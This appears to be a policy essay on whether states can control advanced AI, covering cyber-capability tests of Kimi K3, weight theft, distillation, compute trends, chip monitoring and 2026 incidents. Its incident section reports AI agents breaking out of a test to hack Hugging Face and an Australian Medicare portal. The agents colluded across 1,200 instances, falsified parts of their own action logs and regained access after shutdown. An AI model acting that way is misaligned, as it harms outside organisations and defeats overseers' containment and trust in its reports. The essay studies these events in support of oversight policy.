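The lag mainly gives a government time to prepare. Banks and hospitals can use the best closed models to find and repair their weaknesses before similar tools reach everyone. Four to seven months may be enough to patch a browser, but seems very short for replacing a hospital's old equipment.

### What Kimi K3 could do

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* is the most detailed official test of a model headed for open release. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results on July 23, 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. TechInformed confirms that the company later released them under its own licence.

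The main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

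In a second test, ExploitBench, models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The 41 flaws are in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading closed models produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 produced none of this kind.

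The agencies call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The agencies conclude from the one completed attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

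The agencies also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The versions on sale have their safeguards on, so the comparison overstates the practical advantage of a criminal who uses a closed model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. If the true rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimates that one full run on this network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

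### Stolen and leaked weights

Model weights can be stolen even if the developer never publishes them. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at around 1 TB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. There are also many copies to steal, because developers spread a model across many chips and save it repeatedly during training.

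A public leak of a model's weights has much the same effect as a release. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model continued to circulate.

A spy who steals weights has every reason to keep the theft secret, so the state loses detection and attribution first and may go on believing that only one company has the model. But a theft adds one holder while a release adds thousands, so it raises the total risk much less unless that holder is unusually dangerous. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a small group had the weights. He still rates theft, like release, as almost impossible to reverse, because authorities could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

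A future model might also spread itself. Barnett describes systems that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. A RAND report he cites considers responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. He thinks even those might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

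### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer can copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, a process called distillation. In March 2023, a Stanford group spent less than $600 to make a model called Alpaca. The group used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them.

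Distillation looks like ordinary business because the questions come from paying customers. The company that owns the stronger model may notice a suspicious pattern, but a government won't know unless the company reports it. A copier that spreads its questions over many accounts is also hard to identify, and a government would struggle to compel one that is abroad. Barnett does not include distillation among his pathways. It seems partly reversible, since the company can close the accounts to prevent further copying but cannot take back the answers the copier already has.

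It is unclear how much distillation contributed to the leading open-weight models. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser accused Moonshot of using it, but the Kimi K3 assessment does not include this among its findings. Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 does much better on general tests than at building cyberattacks. Commercial closed models refuse most requests for attacks, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples. But Moonshot might just have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

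This route at least has a limit. Nobody outside a company can query a model before the company releases it, so a rule that delays release also delays the copying.

### Cheaper training

Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute by improving the design of the models, the choice of training text and the later stages of training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

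If the yearly factor is $r$, a thousandfold fall takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln r}$$

years. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today. A modern AI chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second gets through about $3 \times 10^{21}$ in three months, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips for that long. After a thousandfold fall it needs 32, which is four ordinary servers. The table adds an intermediate rate of 6, and shows when a single chip would be enough.

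| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 32 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.5 |

At the slowest rate, a government has time to negotiate a treaty before the thousandfold fall, but at the fastest, the fall could come before a new law takes effect. Both estimates assume that progress continues at the same pace, which is not guaranteed. Better chips would shorten all of these times.

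The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on which models researchers compare. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored somewhat higher on Epoch AI's index with less than a sixth of the compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. But in May 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with about an eighth of the compute, which implies a factor of about 4,000 a year. That cannot be the general rate of progress; the second comparison mostly shows that one company used less compute than another at about the same time.

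Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls also depend on how researchers measure that ability. Measuring how well a model predicts text misses most of the gains from later training, such as practice on problems with answers that a program can check. Benchmark scores include those gains, but they also rise when developers train for the test. Distillation makes the fall in compute look even faster, because the copier's total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

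So a low estimate may describe only progress in training methods, while a high one may describe how quickly followers catch up by every available means. The speed of catching up matters more for state control, because a government that has restricted the leaders still has to worry about the followers. But followers could catch up more slowly if the leaders stopped publishing methods and selling access.

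When training takes less compute, states mainly lose the ability to detect dangerous projects, because a compute threshold identifies only projects that use a lot of it. The European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations already has this problem. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the threshold, while Kimi K2.5, a much more capable open-weight model from January 2026, is below it at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to find the model some other way. A government can lower its threshold, but each reduction covers more universities and small firms whose work is harmless.

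Barnett rates this progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He thinks a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to slow it by restricting some research. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly and notes that only a small number of people can advance the frontier. The interviews would accomplish little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

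Users can also improve some models after training by letting them reason for longer. This moves part of the compute from training to inference, which a training threshold does not count. But if dangerous results require a great deal of such reasoning, only large data centres could provide the compute, and a government might already be monitoring those.

### Small sites and scattered chips

Training normally happens in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps, then sends the others a summary of its changes to the model. Barnett reports that both leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better distributed training methods.

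If the method worked at frontier scale, a developer could divide the 32,000 chips in the example among 32 sites of 1,000 chips each, and a rule that covered only larger sites would miss all of them. The state would again lose detection first, and it could not compel or stop developers it had not found. Barnett rates this as difficult rather than impossible to reverse, because governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A competent developer might disguise the traffic, but it would still have to buy or rent 32,000 chips, which is hard to do unnoticed.

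The chips are also spreading, through legal sales and smuggling. Barnett rates this as difficult to reverse, too. A willing government can track down hidden chips, but searching thousands of sites takes money and political support, and it cannot search sites in another country without that country's consent.

Most of the world's computing power for AI is still in relatively few large data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A small number of factories make nearly all the best chips, so governments can track new chips much more easily than those already sold. The cost of the most advanced training also keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski say it grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, though they rely on a 2024 study.

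Training a frontier model can become more expensive even as training a model of any fixed ability becomes cheaper. If the leading developers triple their spending each year while the cost of any fixed ability falls threefold, then in a year a frontier model will cost about nine times as much as matching today's best. Many more companies will be able to afford to match today's best than the very few that can afford the frontier model. This is reassuring for a government that mainly fears a rival taking the lead. It is much less reassuring if today's best model is already dangerous enough, because a recipe for a pathogen would be just as dangerous after better models exist.

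Similarly, even when AI chips are concentrated, the small share held elsewhere can still be a large number. If the world had 10 million AI chips and officials could account for 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would reach the top of Barnett's range for the number needed to train a frontier model. Their owners would still need to gather them in one place, where somebody might notice, or get distributed training to work at that scale.

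Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise any other point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should start tracking chips and watching developers now, while it costs relatively little. This uncertainty supports his conclusion only if the cost is small. If tracking proved expensive or intrusive, the same uncertainty would mean that governments might bear that burden years too early, or after tracking had stopped being useful.

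## AI agents acting without authorization, and how states responded

A government should find AI easiest to control when a large company keeps the models on its own servers. In 2026, agents belonging to several such companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, without being told to. Governments did little to find out what had happened or to end it, even though the companies had offices and bank accounts that a state could reach.

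### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online on July 8 and later broke into Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

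Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its AI-assisted monitoring picked up the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and it reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they were using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

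OpenAI had missed two chances to prevent the attack. After a security alert on June 27, its staff found agents misusing an internal service during ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 another alert showed that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were on the internet again a day later. On July 17 the company contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

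A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the source of the intrusion. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them were stolen credentials it had already replaced. The source had been identified nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. That is fast for a computer crime, but OpenAI was willing to compare evidence with Hugging Face, whose investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A criminal gang would have been more careful and would not have contacted its victim. The police had received a complaint, but the companies identified the culprit themselves. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there had been no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not establish whether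 the company would withdraw the complaint.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

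METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. The changes were small, but the finding matters a good deal for attribution because investigators and courts would depend on those records to establish what an agent did.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR had so much material to review that it left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting. This would be less of a concern for an investigator with a legal right of entry.

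Stopping the agents was comparatively easy because their model ran on OpenAI's own servers. The company began shutting down the test on July 19, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. But shutting down only that model earlier in the month might not have been enough, because on July 19 agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same internal service. A regulator with the power to order a shutdown would not have known until July 20 which company to give the order to.

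### The Medicare portal

In the other major case, on June 18, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

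OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in November to trace the response. Staff found the email the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on September 19. Meanwhile, an official planned to ask OpenAI not to announce the breach without the agency's agreement, so the government was relying on the company to keep the breach quiet as well as to provide information about it.

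The Australian side had failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Part of the explanation has little to do with AI. The portal was an old system, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Two years earlier, the national auditor had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Better security at the agency might have prevented the breach, regardless of the laws on AI.

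Kwon apologised at the hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A committee in Sydney has no practical way to summon someone from San Francisco. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. The company had recently told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report.

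Of the 84 days, 55 passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, and 29 passed between that record and the email. A duty to report such incidents within 72 hours of finding them would have brought the news to Canberra in mid-August, still 58 days after the breach. To shorten the delay further, a law would have to make companies look for such incidents while their agents are running.

### What other companies found

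Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report from August 6 that Meta had become the latest firm to say its AI had hacked another company. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian account. It describes Google's case as the first known of its kind, though Anthropic's tests went wrong earlier. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log every incident and independent researchers to investigate the worst.

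The public knows of these cases mostly because companies searched their own records, so the number of disclosures partly reflects how hard each company looked. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, and it has informed over 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site, but outsiders cannot check either company's claim.

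In official tests, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. Because the sample is small, the true rate for these tests could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The rate in ordinary use may differ.

Serious incidents can be extremely rare per run and still happen often. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. If it covered two billion, and a thousand of them led to the 100 notifications, only one run in two million went badly enough to require a warning. A test of 122 runs would almost certainly miss a problem that rare.

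### What governments did

Australia has gone furthest, though most of its measures are still plans. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose full report the government did not release. The third is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese describes this as a coming requirement, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty to report. The government also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, under a bill due in 2027. Until then companies can decide whether to report, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes.

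OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty in Australia. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government had known about the breach for weeks, so the lack of a formal report seems a poor explanation for not investigating.

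The better explanation may be that a prosecution would probably fail. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Marles as saying the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But under Australia's Criminal Code, someone who accesses restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it intended no such access. The existing outcome rule therefore covers the act, but there may be nobody who can be punished for it.

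Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" offence that officials are now considering. It would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This would still be a rule about outcomes, but prosecutors would need to prove carelessness instead of intent. A case over the Hugging Face attack might have been fairly strong under such a law, because there had been two earlier alerts. The Medicare breach came before those alerts, so it would have been harder to prosecute.

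The United States has responded more with investigations than with binding requirements. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was examining the leading AI companies. The FTC's probe is weak evidence of a response to the attack, because Axios says it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The companies' September accord with President Trump is voluntary. In early December, mandatory incident reporting was still a proposal before Congress, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No penalty over any of these incidents had come to light by then.

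### Careless testing or loss of control

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that calling AI "rogue" is unhelpful because it shifts blame from people to machines. OpenAI chose to disable safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. They conclude that much of the near-term risk is a matter of containment, which any organisation can practise, and that regulators pay too much attention to public release. Their point about release seems right, since both of OpenAI's incidents happened during internal testing.

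Others consider the incidents more serious. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says its agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University told reporters that the Medicare breach might be a significant escalation. Seeing these events as an early loss of control does not require believing that the agents meant harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

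OpenAI's own data offer some support for the containment view. In later tests, putting a model in the normal ChatGPT setup reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The test also included tasks on which agents were likely to get stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

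But the claim that the models merely followed instructions doesn't fit all the evidence. The Medicare agent's task was to look up spending figures, and nobody told it to break into anything. At Hugging Face, METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. This counts against Woodward and Rogoyski's suggestion that such systems don't represent what their operators intend.

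The company would be the defendant under either reading, because it ran the agents. The readings differ on whether better containment will be enough as models improve. OpenAI repaired its system on July 5 and 6 but lost control of the agents again on July 8. This suggests that better containment may not be enough, but it is not conclusive, because the managers in charge of the repair had not understood how the agents were communicating.

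### A system that copies itself

No state has yet faced an AI system that copies itself to new machines and covers its own running costs. Such a system would be much harder to stop than the agents at Hugging Face, because switching off the developer's servers would leave the copies running.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested four skills a model would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of its own weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copies running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. On the hardest version of each task, it scored above 50% in nine groups. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to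 set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put success on its replication tests at about 60% in 2025, up from 5% in 2023, though AISI still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. The tests measure each step separately, in simulated settings. If the steps were independent, a system that succeeded at each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four in 13% of attempts. In an earlier experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai, two open-weight models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But those models had access to their own weights and did not have to earn money or find a new host, so the experiment left out the hardest parts.

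In the 2026 incidents, which involved real systems, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts and servers, and some regained access after the company had shut them out. AISI had found that earlier models struggled both to obtain resources and to persist. The incidents do not show that agents could support a copy of themselves outside the company.

Hardware would make that expensive, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least eight advanced chips. If each chip cost $5 an hour to rent, a single copy would have to earn or steal about $350,000 a year to cover the rent. Smaller models would be cheaper to run but probably worse at avoiding detection.

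A state would not have to find every copy immediately. Suppose that a copy runs for $T$ days on average before someone shuts it down, and that it takes $s$ days to set up another. Each copy then produces

$$R = \frac{T}{s}$$

new ones on average, and the total shrinks if $R$ is below 1. If setting up a copy takes 30 days, authorities have to find copies within 30 days on average. At 84 days, the time Australia took to learn of the Medicare breach, each copy would leave 2.8 successors. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because a copy that runs every day leaves bills and network traffic that a single break-in does not.

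Governments can already require banks and cloud companies to check identities, and those checks would also slow the spread of new copies. They would not stop copies from running on hijacked machines, whose owners may not know what they are hosting. Officials would have to find those owners one at a time, and some would be in countries that refused to help.

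## Monitoring chips, training runs and capabilities

Governments learned of most of the 2026 break-ins from the companies that had caused them. To monitor AI independently, they could track AI chip sales and locations, a data centre's power use, the work its chips are doing, and the abilities of the resulting model. The model's abilities matter most but are the hardest to measure, while chips are the easiest to observe but give governments little information about how dangerous a model is.

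*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two jobs, which are to check that the computing a company declares is what it claims and to find computing that nobody declared. It describes six largely independent ways to do them. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. States could start using these human sources fairly quickly, though they may learn little if few people are involved and they are loyal. A determined operator could probably still get around the technical methods.

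Ansari (2026) reaches a similar view from the engineering side in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), requiring research, or speculative. Most of those deployable now rely on records or a cooperative operator. The mechanisms most needed for a treaty between states that distrust each other still require research.

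### Chip sales and chip location

States can monitor chips most easily at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips finer than 14 nanometres, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated the most advanced production. A registry could assign every AI chip a number when it leaves the plant and record each later sale and move, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Ansari rates such a registry as a near-term option. Customs agencies can already search trade data for suspicious routes.

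A chip registry is reliable only if the last owner's report is accurate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual way around US restrictions on sales to China. A shell company in a third country, such as Malaysia, buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others contain 10,000. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

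A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes $t$ seconds puts the chip at most

$$d = \frac{c \, t}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is 300,000 km a second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

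Ansari rates the software version of this as near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chip. The method could fail if someone extracted a chip's key and used it elsewhere, or disconnected the chip. However, a chip that stops responding would give officials a reason to visit.

The United States may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach a version to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. That version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group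 that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

### The Megaspeed affair

Nvidia changed its position during a scandal about Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That is about 115,000 chips, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server. US officials suspect that some went to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and no court has found otherwise.

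The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia stopped the sales after a visit to a Megaspeed data centre, where some employees didn't want Nvidia's staff to examine the systems.

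The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had cut it off. By then, Huang had briefly lost his job over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the blacklisting notice cited only a "significant risk" of diversion. After two years of inquiry, the government had still not said publicly whether any chips were missing or, if so, how many.

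Nvidia's own count does not settle whether its chips are being diverted to China. Huang said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He later claimed that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed. At the hearing he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said this happened several steps beyond Nvidia's direct customers and that he had not believed Megaspeed was involved. Senator Elizabeth Warren had said in her opening statement that chips from Megaspeed were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. If she is right, either the count was wrong or someone moved the chips afterwards, which is possible because a count only shows where chips are on the day it is made and a rack of servers fits in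 a lorry.

Lawmakers who questioned Nvidia's general counsel on December 2 said afterwards that they doubted how rigorous the company's controls were. Representative Brian Mast said they were probably those of "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). This is Mast's account of a private session, but Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, himself told senators that he had only recently understood the company's place in geopolitics.

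Routine location checks would have made this dispute much easier to settle, but they would miss a cheaper way around the rules, which is to rent chips abroad and use them remotely. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if the person renting it were in Beijing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

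A state can detect remote use only if data-centre operators check who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari rates this as near-term and treats President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a working precedent. That is too generous, because the Commerce Department had only proposed the customer-identity rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Eastland reports that a Commerce rule of November 2026 takes a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters large enough to train advanced models.

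### Power and workloads

Electricity companies already meter data centres, so a government can find large ones through billing records. It can also use infrared satellites to look for their heat. Ten thousand chips of the H100's generation, with their servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. A hundred such chips draw less than a large supermarket, so they are harder to find by these methods.

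Power monitoring can be deployed now, but only for coarse detection. It can't distinguish training a language model from simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Software trained on such records, together with readings from the chips, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If training runs are rare, though, most of the jobs it flags will be something else. For example, if a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs in a month, ten of them training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch nine or ten of the runs and also flag about 50 other jobs. Investigators could check 60 jobs by hand, but the 95% figure comes from a test in which nobody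 was trying to hide training. Cloud records also don't cover companies that own their chips.

For more certainty, an inspector can rerun part of the training. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks one saved copy, repeats the training on the data recorded after it, and checks that the result matches the next copy. The inspector can then use power readings to estimate how much computing the whole site could have done. If the declared runs account for only 60% of it, the developer has to explain the rest. It might say that its chips often sat idle, which is hard to disprove. Ansari rates these methods as requiring research, and Baker and colleagues add that no one yet has good tests for data designed to fool the rerun.

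A meter inside each chip would be simpler. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, a dangerous model could by then need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute it needs now.

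### Estimating the compute in a training run

Someone who knows a few facts about a cluster can estimate the compute $C$ of a training run:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ the operations each can do per second at best, $u$ the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation), and $t$ the time in seconds. With 10,000 chips, $10^{15}$ operations a second, 40% utilisation and 30 days, the total is

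$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.59 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{25}$$

which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach that threshold and one a hundred times lower.

| Chips | Time to reach $10^{25}$ | Time to reach $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 100 | 8 years | 29 days |
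| 8 (one server) | 99 years | 1 year |

A cluster of 100 such chips would take eight years to reach the $10^{25}$ threshold. No developer will wait that long for a model that will be obsolete in a year, so a government enforcing the threshold can ignore clusters of that size. If it assumes that no developer trains for more than a year, it needs to watch clusters of about 800 chips or more. That number falls as chips get faster.

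The estimate is rough. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates, but can only put utilisation between 20% and 50%, gets a total between $5 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. That range includes the threshold, so the outsider can't tell whether the rule applies. Errors in counting chips also matter, because an inventory that missed 5% of a buyer's 115,000 chips would leave out 5,750, enough to reach $10^{25}$ in about 50 days.

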